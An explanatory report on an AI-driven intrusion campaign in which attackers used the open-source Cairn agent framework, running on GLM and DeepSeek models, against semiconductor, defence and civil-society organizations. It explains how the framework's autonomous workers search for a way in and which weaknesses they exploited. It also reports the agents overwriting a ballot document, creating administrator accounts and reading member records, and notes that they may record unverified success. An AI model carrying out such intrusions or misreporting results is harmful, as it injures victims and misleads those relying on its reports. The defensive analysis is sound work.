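# The Cairn intrusion campaign against at least 19 organizations, reported by Unit 42 in November 2026

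## Penetration testing by AI agents and how Cairn works

Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes an intrusion campaign that Chinese-speaking attackers ran with Cairn, an open-source AI agent framework. Unit 42, the threat research and incident response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the report on 12 November 2026. Its researchers counted 25 operations against at least 19 organizations in August and September, and the attackers gained access or took data at 10 of those organizations, as Zorz reported in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026).

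### Penetration testing and AI agents

Cairn comes out of penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Testers look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a program or its setup that let an outsider do what the owner never meant to allow. An exploit is the code or crafted input that takes advantage of such a flaw. Often a tester can get in without an exploit by using a credential, which is whatever a system accepts as proof of identity, usually a password or a digital key. A login page accepts a correct password even if it was guessed.

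Penetration testing is mostly search. The tester finds out which machines respond and what software they run, tries something, and uses the result to choose what to try next. Intruders do the same without the owner's permission. Because permission doesn't change the technique, a tool that is good for testers is generally good for intruders too.

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when other software runs it in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. The software around the model, called the framework or sometimes the "harness", assigns the tasks, runs the tools and stores the findings.

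The framework can greatly affect what a model achieves. Tencent (2026) ran GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, inside its own security system on CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents reproduce software vulnerabilities. The model solved 1,265 of 1,506 tasks (84.0%) at the first attempt. Zhipu had reported 68.7% for the same model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The gap of 15.3 percentage points does not isolate the framework's effect, because different companies ran the tests and Tencent was measuring its own product. But since the model was the same in both tests, something outside it must account for the gap.

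### The models in the campaign

The attackers ran Cairn on three models from two Chinese companies: Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro. Zhipu launched GLM 5.2 in mid-June 2026 for long coding tasks and agent work, and says it can take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once (Sunil, 2026, *DeepSeek 2.0?*). Pro is presumably the stronger of the two V4 versions, since Zorz says the attackers appear to have switched to it for targets that had resisted Flash.

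Both companies release open-weight models, meaning they publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model privately, with no provider able to read the requests or close the account. Because the hardware is expensive, many people instead rent access to an open-weight model through an online service, whose provider can do both.

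### Cairn as a search

A developer known as oritera published Cairn on the code-sharing site GitHub. It is unrelated to CAIRN, a toolkit that Cisco's research group Talos released in September 2026 for hunting and classifying malware that incorporates AI.

oritera's *Cairn*, the documentation that accompanies the code, presents the framework as a general problem solver, with penetration testing as the first field in which it has proved itself. The reasoning is that a penetration test has a known starting point (the address of a system) and a clear finish (control of the machine, say), while the path between them is unknown. One can picture every possible situation along the way as a point in a huge space, with each action leading from one point to another. Testing then amounts to searching that space for a route. A mathematical proof has the same shape, with axioms at one end and the theorem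 at the other.

A Cairn user needs to supply only an origin and a goal. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, says the agents then plan, act and adjust "without the operator choosing each next step" (Greig, 2026, *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*). According to Zorz, this loop ends when the model determines that the goal is met, when it runs out of options, or when the operator stops it.

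The agents, which Cairn calls workers, keep everything they learn on a shared board. It holds three kinds of entry.

- A *fact* is a finding that a worker has made and regards as confirmed.
- An *intent* is a direction that looks worth exploring and that nobody has explored yet.
- A *hint* is advice from a human. The operator can add one at any moment, and the workers take it in the next time they read the board.

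Facts and intents form a graph that grows from the origin toward the goal. The operator can steer Cairn with hints without taking over, so it is more open to human input than "autonomous" suggests.

Workers perform three types of task. In the first, *bootstrap*, a worker tries to solve the whole problem and writes down a fact even if it fails. In a *reason* task, a worker reads the entire board and checks whether the facts show that the goal has been reached. If so, it declares the project complete; if not, it can add new intents or leave the board as it is. In an *explore* task, a worker claims one intent, carries it out and reports one fact. Reasoning and exploring then alternate, although several workers can explore at once.

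In Cairn, the worker that explores an intent also reports the resulting fact, and a worker of the same kind judges whether the goal has been met. oritera describes no separate step in which a second agent repeats the work to check it. A "fact" on the board is therefore a model's report of what it found, and it may be wrong because models sometimes misread results.

### A worked example

A word ladder shows the mechanism on a small scale. The player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every word along the way must be real. Suppose somebody gives Cairn the origin COLD and the goal WARM.

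| Step | What happens | The board afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A person enters the origin and the goal. | Origin COLD, goal WARM |
| 1. Bootstrap | A worker tries the whole puzzle, gets as far as CORD and sticks. | The above, plus **fact 1**: COLD → CORD works |
| 2. Reason | A worker sees that the goal is still out of reach and proposes two directions. | The above, plus **intent A**: go on from CORD; **intent B**: work backwards from WARM |
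| 3. Explore | A worker claims intent B and finds a word next to WARM. | Facts 1 and **2**: WARD → WARM works. Intent A is open, intent B is done |
| 4. Hint | The person looks at the board and adds some advice. | The above, plus the **hint**: find a word one letter away from both CORD and WARD |
| 5. Explore | A worker claims intent A, reads the hint and finds CARD. | Facts 1, 2 and **3**: CORD → CARD → WARD works. The hint remains, and both intents are done |
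| 6. Reason | A worker reads the three facts, which join up. | The same entries, and the project is complete: COLD, CORD, CARD, WARD, WARM |

The worker in step 5 relied on a word that a different worker had found in step 3. The two exchanged no messages, and the worker in step 5 needed no information about the other. If the search from CORD had found nothing, the worker would have reported that as its fact, and later workers could have avoided repeating it.

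The hint narrowed the search, but a worker still had to find the missing word, CARD. The human's help was visible on the board but not in the finished ladder.

### Why the workers have no fixed roles

Designers of agent systems often decide in advance how to divide the work among a system's parts. In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) reviewed existing penetration-testing systems in terms of a planner, an executor and a perceptor. In March 2026, they still considered fully automated testing a significant research challenge. Dividing the work this way makes sense when each part has something the others lack. For example, the planner has the plan and must pass it to the executor.

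Cairn keeps its plan on a board with all its other information. New workers can read the same facts, intents and hints there as experienced ones, so any worker can take the next job. Each job is defined by an intent, which Cairn creates during the search. If a worker stops halfway, another can pick up the problem from the board. oritera calls this *stigmergy*, biologists' word for the way ants coordinate through the trails they leave on the ground rather than by communicating directly.

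Bytex entered Cairn in a contest for penetration-testing agents in April 2026. Tencent Cloud's *Tsec-Hackathon*, the contest's official archive, summarizes the team's view as a rejection of predefined roles, which the team considered a projection of human limits. The reasoning seems to be that people specialize because nobody can learn everything, but two copies of one language model contain the same knowledge, and labelling one of them "planner" doesn't give it any more.

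The contest did not settle which approach is better. Cairn was the only entry to solve every problem, but it finished third, and the winning team used fixed roles: a manager, a solver, and an observer that watches without interfering. The winners also worked on compressing text, because a model's work tends to get worse as its input grows. A shared board can cause the same problem, because every worker that reasons has to read all of it, and each new fact makes it longer.

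The board is an old idea. In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a speech-recognition program, Hearsay-II, around a "blackboard". People are now using the idea again with language models, and not only in security. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes how ten engineers at the software consultancy Thoughtworks rediscovered it by accident while trying to coordinate AI agents.

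### Server, dispatcher and worker containers

Three components implement the design. The server stores the board and keeps its entries consistent. The dispatcher reads the board, decides which task is due and gives it to a worker as a written prompt. The workers return their results in a set format. Only the dispatcher enters these results on the board, which prevents several workers from changing it at the same time.

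Workers normally run in a *container*, a compartment on a computer with its own files and programs, closed off from the rest of the machine. Each project gets one container, which several workers can share. The dispatcher creates and removes the containers, while the board stays on disk with the server. Keeping the board helps the operator because a search can go on for days. It also means that an outsider who reaches the server may find the whole history of an operation, including the goals the operator typed.

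A fuller version of the documentation, *Cairn*, also describes a local mode without containers. In this mode, the workers run directly on the dispatcher's machine, without isolation and with all the permissions of the person who started them, so the user's own computer is the first at risk.

Cairn contains no language model. Its workers run on one of three existing agent programs: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, or Pi. The user sets the address of the model that the program calls, so a campaign could run Cairn on open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek. Zhipu, for example, ran GLM-5.1 inside Claude Code for its own CyberGym test. DEV.co's *Cairn*, a catalogue entry by a software development agency, reports no documented support for open-weight models.

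### Release, licence and authorized use

DEV.co dates the project to April 2026 and version 0.2.1 to 10 May. It spread fast for a new security tool. In late May, SourcePulse's *Cairn*, an automated profile of the project, showed 1,212 stars, which GitHub users use to bookmark projects they like. By the end of June, DEV.co counted about 1,900 stars and 269 forks, which are copies other users made to work on the code themselves. Cairn had been freely available for months before the first operations Unit 42 described, and the attackers ran a modified copy of it.

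The licence is version 3 of the GNU Affero General Public License. It lets anyone use and change the code, but anyone who distributes a changed version, or offers one to users over a network, must make its source code available to the people who receive or use it. oritera sells a separate licence to companies that want to avoid this obligation.

The documentation limits Cairn to systems whose owners have given explicit permission, warns that unauthorized use may be illegal, and holds the user fully responsible. Such a limit would be hard to build into the engine, which according to DEV.co has no scanners or exploits of its own and coordinates whatever tools the operator adds. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), an investigation for the security company NorForge, calls Cairn an AI-powered hacking system "in this setting". The qualification is fair, because the same engine could also solve a word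 ladder puzzle. DEV.co also points out that Cairn does not check whether a target is legitimate. The framework does not stop an operator who enters somebody else's address as the origin.

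## The attackers' operation records and what they show

### What Unit 42 worked from

Unit 42's report appears to rely mainly on the operation records, which are the tasks, findings and results that Cairn stored as it worked. The report covers 25 operations, each a single task with its own starting point and goal, in only about 2,100 words. It doesn't name the targeted organizations, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026).

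Unit 42 knew how long the operations lasted, which model each one used and what information an operator had supplied at the start. A victim's logs would contain almost none of this, because they record only what arrives from outside. The researchers must therefore have seen data from the attackers' side, most likely from the Cairn server. They also published a picture of the login page for the attackers' copy of Cairn, and Zorz reproduces the picture.

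News accounts of the report don't explain how Unit 42 obtained the records. The picture of the login page doesn't settle the question, since a login page is meant to keep outsiders out. In similar cases the attackers were careless. Greig reports that on 10 September Amazon's threat intelligence team found a publicly accessible server running Cairn and could read its history, including the operator's earlier prompts. Snorre found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels that were probably in malicious use. In an earlier investigation of a different attacker, Unit 42 got its material because the attacker's AI agent had started a file server in its own home directory, which exposed the tools and files it was working with. Unit 42 may have obtained these records through a similar exposure, but that is a guess.

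How researchers obtained the records affects how complete they are. Researchers who copy a whole server get everything still on it, while those who look through an open panel see only what is there that day. Either way, the attackers could have run other operations from another machine, so the real total may be higher than the 25 that Unit 42 counted.

Unit 42 also belongs to a company that sells protection against such attacks, and the report's web page lists 13 of the company's products and services, which is a reason to watch for exaggeration. But Unit 42 is quite restrained on one important point. In its view, AI increased the number of attacks and the range of systems they reached but did not make them more sophisticated. The journalists who covered the report took their figures from it, so their agreement doesn't confirm the figures.

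### Counting operations and organizations

The attackers gained access or took data at 10 of at least 19 organizations. That is 53% of the organizations if there were exactly 19, but EconoTimes points out that the totals don't show how many of the 25 operations succeeded, because Unit 42 could not link every operation to a specific target.

Rough limits on the success rate are still possible. If each operation had exactly one target and there were exactly 19 targets, the ten breached organizations account for at least ten successes and the other nine for at least nine failures. At most 16 of the 25 operations could then have succeeded, which puts the success rate between 40% and 64%. The assumptions may be wrong. An operation could have covered several organizations from the start, or spread from one organization's systems into another's.

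The 53% is also uncertain, because 19 is a minimum. If some of the unlinked operations had other targets, these were presumably organizations with no known breach, which would lower the rate. If each operation had one target, there were at most 25 organizations, and the rate would be at least 40%. The real figure is probably closer to 53% than to 40%, because the attackers seem to have tried some targets more than once, which would mean fewer organizations than operations.

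"Access or data" is also a broad category, which would cover both an organization where the attackers only read some exposed records and one where they created administrator accounts. Even a reliable success rate would not predict how Cairn would do against organizations in general, because the operators picked these targets and already knew a good deal about at least one of them.

### Two months or two weeks

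Unit 42 dates the operations to August and September, but Zorz also writes that the attackers tried to break into 19 organizations within two weeks. The whole campaign may have fallen within 14 days around the turn of the month, beginning between 19 and 31 August. Or the attackers may have targeted the 19 organizations in one two-week burst, with other operations before or after it. EconoTimes reports that the campaign ran from August through September, which fits the second explanation slightly better. The news accounts give no exact dates to settle this.

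Zorz describes the attempts as simultaneous, but 19 intrusions probably weren't running at every moment. The longest operations lasted a little over two days. If all 25 had lasted 50 hours, they would have totaled 1,250 hours. Spread over two weeks, or 336 hours, that is an average of fewer than four operations at a time. The attackers may have started many of them together, in which case the number would have been much higher for a day or two and then dropped. It seems safe to say that the operations overlapped, and that whoever ran them did not have to finish with one organization before starting on the next.

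### How an operation ran

An operator often typed little more than an organization's domain name and a one-line goal. The agents' loop then took over.

Unless the operator stopped it, an operation ended when the model judged that it had met the goal or run out of options. Cairn's listing of an operation as complete therefore reflects the model's judgment. The model could have wrongly reported success or stopped while a way in was still open.

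The shortest operation lasted about 20 minutes and the longest more than 50 hours. An operation's length is a poor guide to its outcome. An agent may get in within minutes through an unchanged default password, or find just as quickly that there is nothing to attack. Long operations can also fail. According to Greig, one unsuccessful Cairn attempt took 148 actions over 16 hours. It was part of the attacks on East Asian universities that Amazon investigated, which were separate from this campaign. At that pace, roughly one action every six and a half minutes, a 20-minute operation would have had room for three actions and a 50-hour one for about 460. The pace in Unit 42's cases may have been quite different, because it depends on the model, the tools and how many workers are exploring at once.

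A human intruder who has failed for 16 hours has lost two working days and would have good reason to try another target, while the operator of a failed Cairn run has lost some computing time and hardly any attention. Difficult targets that were once not worth the trouble may therefore become worth trying, even if most attempts fail.

### The attackers' copy of Cairn and its models

The attackers ran a customized copy of Cairn on a server in Hong Kong. Zorz reports that this copy included a pack of exploitation skills that the public project lacks. A skill is a set of written instructions, often with small programs attached, that a model can open for a particular kind of task. A skill for testing login pages, for example, might list common flaws and the order in which to check for them.

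The pack makes it harder to say what Cairn itself contributed. Since the public version has no exploits of its own, the pack probably supplied expertise that the framework lacks. Training also gave the models a lot of security knowledge. An operation could have succeeded because of the search on the shared board, the pack, the model, or simply a weak password on the target. Separating these causes would require running the same operations with one part removed, which attackers have no reason to do. Because of the pack, a company that tests its defences with the public version of Cairn also faces a somewhat different tool from the one the attackers used.

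Thirteen operations used GLM 5.2, eight used V4 Flash, and four used V4 Pro. None of the models refused the work. Since these numbers add up to 25, Unit 42 evidently counted one model per operation, and an attacker who wanted to change models would have started a new operation. That helps explain why there were more operations than known targets.

The attackers appear to have compared the models, but their choices can't be used to rank them. The news accounts don't break down the successes by model, and such a breakdown would be misleading because Pro was given targets where Flash had already failed. Pro could therefore have a lower success rate than Flash and still be the better model. The attackers may have preferred GLM for its results, but price or habit would explain its larger share just as well.

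The switch to Pro shows more about the people involved, because someone had to notice that an operation had failed, decide that the target was worth another attempt, and choose a different model. Cairn can continue a search for days, but nothing in its published design would make it start again with a model from outside the setup it was given.

### The human share of the work

According to EconoTimes, the operators chose the targets and goals, sometimes supplied earlier research, and could intervene while an operation was running. The agents did most of the other work. They looked for weaknesses, decided what to try, tried it, and recorded what they found.

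The best-documented case of earlier research is an operation against a company that supplies equipment to the semiconductor industry. The task came with the addresses of the company's VPN gateways, as well as group names and shared group passwords for several of its sites. Staff connect through these gateways to reach an internal network from outside. Some VPN systems use a shared group password alongside each person's own login. An agent that starts with this information can skip much of the search.

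Zorz concludes that someone must have gathered this intelligence beforehand, but it is unclear who did so and how. A person may have collected it by hand, or the attackers may have bought it or found it in an earlier operation with the help of AI. The case proves that the agents did not find everything themselves, and that at least one operation began with far more than a domain name and a line of text, but not that people did the difficult part. Zorz doesn't report whether the attempt succeeded. If it did, it would be a poor example of what Cairn can do without prior intelligence.

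How often the operators stepped in is harder to assess, because it can't be inferred from their ability to do so. Agents that run for 50 hours on one typed sentence are much more independent than agents that a person corrects every hour. If the attackers' copy kept the hints of the public version, someone with the full records could count them. That count would be a better measure of the agents' independence than any figure in the news accounts.

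Anthropic arrived at a comparable figure for another campaign in 2025, when it investigated Chinese state hackers who had used its models. It estimated that AI performed 80% to 90% of the attack operations. People intervened at only four to six critical decision points per target, according to HSToday's *Chinese state hackers weaponized AI to launch dozens of autonomous cyberattacks*. Such percentages can understate the human role because they count every step equally. If a person picks a target and the agents then take 148 actions, the person has performed less than 1% of the steps, but there would have been no attack without that choice, and a different choice would have produced a different victim.

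The title of Unit 42's report uses the word "autonomous", which fairly describes how the agents worked once an operation had begun but overstates their independence in the campaign as a whole. During an operation, the agents chose their own route and could continue for two days without instructions. But people decided whom to attack and why, set up the server, picked the models, and returned to the targets that had resisted. There is no sign that an agent selected an organization on its own.

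"Automation" may be the better word, and Andy Piazza of Unit 42 uses it. *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* (Jones, 2026) quotes him as saying that Cairn and similar tools let attackers "hit more targets faster". That claim doesn't depend on how independent the agents were. The working hours of skilled people used to limit how many intrusions an attacker could attempt at once. If Unit 42 is right that one operator or a small team ran all 25 operations, that limit is now much looser, even if those people were giving hints throughout.

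### How far the records can be trusted

Some entries in a Cairn record are more reliable than others. The text of a goal is whatever the operator typed, and the software can log when a task began and which model it called without relying on the model's output. Unless somebody has tampered with the server, these entries are good evidence of what the attackers wanted and when they tried to get it.

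The facts on the board are weaker evidence because the models write them and, at least in the public version, no second agent repeats the work. Suppose a worker tries a password, mistakes the page the website returns for the inside of an account, and records that the password works. Later workers treat this as established and build on it, so one mistake can produce several entries that seem to support each other but are all based on the same page. A researcher would need the website's original response to find the error.

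At a US teachers' union, Cairn logged access to more than a million member records. That entry could be accurate even if a worker had only seen the record count, had permission to open every record, and opened just a few. Copying them all would take time and leave traces in network traffic. EconoTimes notes that Unit 42's findings did not establish that the attackers copied every record they accessed. The million is therefore best read as the number of records the attackers could open, of which they copied an unknown share.

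Changes to a victim's system are easier to verify. For instance, Unit 42 reported unauthorized administrator accounts at a semiconductor company, and the company can look for those accounts without relying on anything a model wrote. Outsiders can't check this because they don't know which organizations to ask.

In the earlier case of the exposed file server, the attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets, and Unit 42 could confirm success at only three, according to IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI enabled autonomous hacking campaign*. Some of the other attempts may also have succeeded, but the evidence wasn't good enough to confirm them. The news accounts don't describe how Unit 42 arrived at the 10 organizations in the Cairn campaign, so it's unclear whether all 10 met the same standard or whether some rest on the agents' reports alone.

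A record of an intrusion does not prove that it was a crime. Alongside the malicious panels, Snorre found a considerable number that apparently belonged to legitimate red teams, testers whom organizations hire to attack them as a real intruder would. The agents perform the same actions in both cases. In this campaign an innocent explanation is very unlikely, since chip companies, defence policy bodies and human rights groups would hardly all have hired the same tester within a few weeks. That conclusion depends on looking at the operations together, and a single one found alone on a server might be much harder to classify.

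The records also cover only activity in Cairn, so they don't show what the attackers did with the data. If an agent finds a working password, a person can use it months later from another computer without creating a new entry on the board. An operation that ended after 20 minutes may therefore have been the start of a much longer intrusion.

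## The organizations targeted and what the attackers reached

### Targets by sector

Zorz puts 14 of the organizations into three groups: seven in the semiconductor and advanced-manufacturing supply chain, three in defence or defence policy, and four in human rights and civil society.

These labels are broad. The chip supply chain includes companies that make machines, chemicals or parts for chip factories, so few of the seven may make chips themselves. "Defence or defence policy" could cover a weapons manufacturer or an institute that publishes papers on military strategy, and the only breach in this group with published details concerns policy. Civil society usually means organizations outside government and business, such as charities, campaign groups and unions.

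The news accounts give almost no information about the remaining organizations, of which there are at least five. Two of them may be an industry standards body and a US teachers' union, both of which the attackers breached. Zorz doesn't assign either to a group, but the union would fit under civil society, and the standards body could belong with the chip companies if it serves their industry.

The number of American targets is also unclear. Jones describes a campaign against key US sectors, but the accounts identify only the teachers' union as a US organization. The attackers reached a defence-policy programme that had users with US military and government addresses, so the programme is probably American or works closely with American officials.

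Details are public for only four of the ten breaches. The other six may have been less serious, since researchers tend to describe their most striking cases, but Unit 42 may also have withheld details that would have identified a victim. The missing details matter most for the human rights groups, because none of the four described breaches clearly involves one. Such a group may hold the names of witnesses or dissidents, so even a small leak could do more harm than a much larger one elsewhere.

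### Access, viewing, copying and alteration

In the table below, "access" means the attackers could have entered the system or seen the data. "Viewing" means they looked at the data, "copying" means they kept a copy, and "alteration" means they changed something on the victim's system.

Viewing a record is hard to separate from copying it, because a server shows a record by sending it to the visitor's machine. When an AI agent opens a record, the text normally goes to the model, and the agent's framework may store it with other results. An agent that views 500 records has therefore taken them out of the organization, even if nobody saves them as a separate file.

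| Organization | Access | Viewing | Copying | Alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Yes | Probably some | None reported | Yes, a ballot document |
| Teachers' union | Yes | Probably some | Unknown amount | None reported |
| Semiconductor company | Yes | None reported | None reported | Yes, new accounts and a token |
| Defence-policy programme | Yes | Probably some | Probably some | None reported |

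"None reported" means only that the news accounts mention none. For example, an administrator can usually open a great deal, so the attackers may well have looked around the semiconductor company's system without it being reported.

### The industry standards body

Companies use a standards body to agree on technical specifications, such as the dimensions of a part or the format machines use to exchange data. Members typically discuss a draft and then vote on it.

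The attackers used password spraying, trying a few common passwords on many accounts to avoid the locks that many systems apply after repeated failures on one account. It produced dozens of valid credentials, according to Zorz. Other flaws let the attackers log in as any customer they chose and control meeting and voting functions. The body also had a cloud storage location that accepted files without a login, and the attackers used it to overwrite a document in a live ballot.

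The overwritten document is the clearest case of damage in the campaign, but the reason for it is unclear. A spy would gain little by replacing a file that members were using, because somebody would probably notice. An agent may have only been checking whether it could write to the storage, though a careful human tester would have done that with a new, harmless file. Neither Zorz nor EconoTimes reports what the attackers put in the document or whether anyone voted on the wrong text.

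Neither account reports that the attackers cast or changed a vote, although they had control over voting functions. Rigging a ballot would be risky, since a company that checked the result might see a vote it hadn't cast. Reading drafts and votes would be safer and perhaps more useful, because they can show where an industry is heading, and which companies disagree, well before a standard comes out.

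The credentials could also be useful outside the standards body. People often reuse passwords, so a member's login may work at their own company too. A message from a member's real account is more convincing than one from a stranger.

### The teachers' union

At the union, a weakness in how the website created accounts let the attackers produce valid sessions. A session is the temporary proof of identity that a site gives a browser after a login, so that the user doesn't have to enter the password on every page. The site treats anyone who can produce a valid session as logged in, even if they never logged in.

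Cairn's log lists access to more than one million member records, roughly 31,000 contacts and staff password hashes. The contacts, which may include people outside the union, came from a customer relationship management system, a database for keeping track of the people an organization deals with. The number of people affected may be lower than the number of member records, since a union can keep records of former members or hold two records for one person.

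Jones writes that the hackers "exposed" more than a million records of personal data at one organization, evidently the union. The log is evidence only of access, and there is no report that the hackers published the records.

The password hashes are a smaller set of data but possibly a more dangerous one. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that a system stores in place of the password itself. Nobody can simply unscramble it, but someone with a copy can guess a password, scramble the guess in the same way and see whether the two match. Attackers can do this on their own computers, where no login page limits the number of guesses. They tend to find weak passwords quickly but may never find long, random ones. The danger depends on whether the attackers copied the hashes, how the union scrambled the passwords and how strong the passwords were, and none of this is public.

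The likely dangers to members depend on what their records contain, which the accounts of the Cairn campaign don't list. If the records hold only names and contact details, the main concern is phishing (fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). A fake message that correctly names the reader's union is easier to believe. Tom's Guide's *Half a million teachers hit in major data breach* covers an earlier, separate breach at PSEA, a teachers' union in Pennsylvania, which exposed Social Security numbers and financial data. It warned members about phishing, account takeovers, fraud and identity theft.

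### The semiconductor company

The attackers entered the semiconductor company's system by brute force, trying one password after another until one worked. The credential they found belonged to a production system, which normally means a live system that the business relies on rather than a copy for testing. Nothing in the news accounts indicates that the attackers reached any manufacturing equipment, which "production" could also suggest at a chip company.

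Once inside, the attackers created new administrator accounts and a persistent API token. An API (application programming interface) is the part of a system that other programs use, and a token is a string of characters that a program sends instead of a password. "Persistent" suggests that the token works for a long time rather than expiring after a session.

These additions matter more than the original password because changing that password alone would have left the attackers with the new accounts and perhaps the token. The attackers may have wanted a way to return, or an agent with a goal such as "gain control" may have created the accounts to prove that it had succeeded. The company had to find and remove each addition to be sure of shutting the attackers out.

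The evidence indicates that the attackers gained access to the semiconductor company's system and made changes, but not that they stole chip designs. Zorz and EconoTimes don't mention design files or say what the system was for. What an administrator could reach would depend on whether it was, for example, a customer portal or a design archive.

### The defence-policy programme

The smallest of the four breaches involved about 500 user records from a defence-policy programme. The weakness was an open registration endpoint, the address where a website's software handles new sign-ups. Zorz's short description could mean either that the endpoint gave records to anyone who requested them or that anyone could register and then see other users.

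Some of the records contained .mil or .gov addresses, which belong to the US military and government bodies in the United States. Unit 42 could hardly have known this from a count alone, so the agent had probably received at least some of the addresses, and Cairn had probably stored them. The evidence that records were copied is therefore somewhat stronger here than at the union, even though the number of records is about two thousand times smaller.

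The list of email addresses is valuable because it connects about 500 people to one defence programme, even though many officials share their addresses freely. An attacker could send those people an invitation or a document that appears to come from the programme. There is no report that anyone did so, or that the attackers reached classified material.

### The weaknesses they used

Unit 42 attributes the intrusions to familiar kinds of flaw. Zorz lists six:

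- **Authentication bypass.** Authentication is the check that a user is who they claim to be. A bypass is any way around it, such as a page that the developers forgot to put behind the login. The flaw at the teachers' union belongs here.
- **Insecure direct object reference.** A website gives each record an identifier, such as a number, and shows the record to anyone who supplies it without checking whether that person may see it. One customer can then read another's invoice.
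- **Mass-assignment privilege escalation.** A website lets users edit their own details but accepts changes to more fields than it should. If one of those fields sets the type of account, an ordinary user can become an administrator.
- **Weak and default credentials.** Users choose passwords that are easy to guess, or an organization leaves the manufacturer's original password in place. Password guessing worked at both the standards body and the semiconductor company.
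- **Exposed cloud APIs.** An organization leaves an interface to its cloud services open to the internet without proper checks. The standards body's writable storage seems to be an example.
- **Old public CVEs.** CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number. If an entry is old, the software's maker has usually had time to publish a fix, and the user hasn't installed it.

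The matches between flaws and breaches are inferences from short descriptions, and some cases could fit under two headings. None of the four breaches clearly depended on an old CVE. The agents may have used old CVEs in the six breaches without published details, or they may have found those flaws without getting any further. The list doesn't show how often each weakness led to a breach.

"Familiar" describes the kind of flaw, and the particular flaw may have been new to everyone. Software companies publish old CVEs with the affected versions, so a simple scanner can look for them by checking version numbers. But a website that shows one customer's records to another often has a mistake in the organization's own code, which no catalogue lists. To find it, an attacker has to work out what the site is for and who should see what, then test whether the site enforces those limits.

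Human testers have done this for decades, which supports Unit 42's view that AI did not make the attacks more complex. But the work is slow, so a small organization with a badly written website may once have been safe mainly because no skilled person had bothered to examine it, and AI agents weaken that protection.

Guessing common passwords, by contrast, takes no understanding of a website, and simple programs did it long before language models existed. At the semiconductor company, an agent may have contributed little to guessing the password and more to the later steps of recognizing what the credential opened and creating the accounts. Reports of the breach don't separate these steps.

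### Victims' statements and later consequences

There appears to be no public statement from any of the organizations, and no notice to union members that is clearly about this breach. Nor is there any report of fraud, phishing or a disputed standards vote resulting from the campaign. The silence isn't surprising, since Unit 42 didn't name the victims and an organization that came forward would be identifying itself.

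The union could still notify its members. Every US state has a law that requires organizations to tell people about certain data breaches, but the laws differ on which kinds of data count and on whether access alone is enough. The attackers could access a million records, but the number they copied is unknown, which may affect whether the union has to notify its members. Tom's Guide reported that PSEA set up a notification page and offered affected members 12 months of free identity protection. Members of the union in this campaign can't take up a similar offer, and have no particular reason to watch for suspicious messages, until they learn that it was their union.

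## The evidence for who was behind the campaign

Unit 42's main judgment, as quoted by Zorz, is "We assess with moderate confidence that this activity represents China-nexus intelligence collection". The researchers track the activity as CL-STA-1238 and believe that one operator or a small team ran all of it.

The sentence makes two claims, that the attackers had some connection with China and that they wanted information. Either claim could be wrong on its own, since the attackers could be Chinese-speaking thieves or spies from another country. Neither claim implies that the Chinese government was involved, because the security industry uses "China-nexus" for activity that analysts connect with China, whether or not officials directed it. According to EconoTimes, Unit 42 said that its evidence did not confirm the government's involvement.

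### How Unit 42 names attackers

Unit 42 has published its method, the Attribution Framework, which has three levels.

| Level | Form of the name | What Unit 42 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Activity cluster | CL, a motive tag and a number | Usually two or more related events, such as attacks on similar victims within a short time. The attacker can be unknown |
| Temporary threat group | TGR, a motive tag and a number | Confidence that a single actor is responsible, normally after at least six months of observation |
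| Named threat actor | A constellation name, such as Stately Taurus | High confidence and strong evidence from several reliable sources |

The motive tags are STA for state-sponsored, CRI for criminal, MIX for both and UNK for unknown. The number shows only the order in which Unit 42 created the labels. CL-STA-1238 is therefore a cluster, the lowest level, with a suspected state motive. Unit 42's *It's All in the Name* explains that a cluster must pass through the middle level before it can become a named actor. A review board drawn from several research teams checks each promotion.

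The known operations fell within two months, so the low attribution level may partly reflect how little time had passed. Unit 42 can promote a cluster early if it has an exceptional amount of good data, but operation records may not be enough. Its analysts use the Diamond Model, which describes an intrusion by its adversary, infrastructure, capability and victim. Operation records contain plenty about tools and victims but may contain almost nothing about the adversary.

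Analysts grade each piece of evidence from A to F for the reliability of its source and from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. Data from Unit 42's own monitoring starts at A for reliability. An IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, starts at 4 for credibility ("doubtfully true"), because unrelated services can share an address and it can soon pass to someone else.

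The framework has no formula for turning these grades into "moderate confidence". Unit 42 follows the wording standard of the US intelligence agencies, which uses confidence to describe how good the evidence is and expresses likelihood separately, so moderate confidence doesn't correspond to a percentage. It means that a judgment is plausible and has credible support, but not enough to call it firm.

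### A state label without proof of state direction

*It's All in the Name* describes the state-sponsored tag as a "hypothesis of the actor's motivation", which researchers can form before they know who the actor is. This partly explains how they can use the tag when the evidence doesn't confirm a state's involvement. The tag is still a real claim, though, since they could have chosen UNK.

State sponsorship is a relationship with a government that pays for or directs the work, not strictly a motive like collecting intelligence. Someone could steal a list of defence contacts hoping to sell it to an agency that never asked for it. Unit 42 has no tag for espionage with an unknown sponsor, so it would have to label that case STA or UNK. Anyone who sees only the code CL-STA-1238 in a database will probably take it for a stronger accusation than Unit 42 made.

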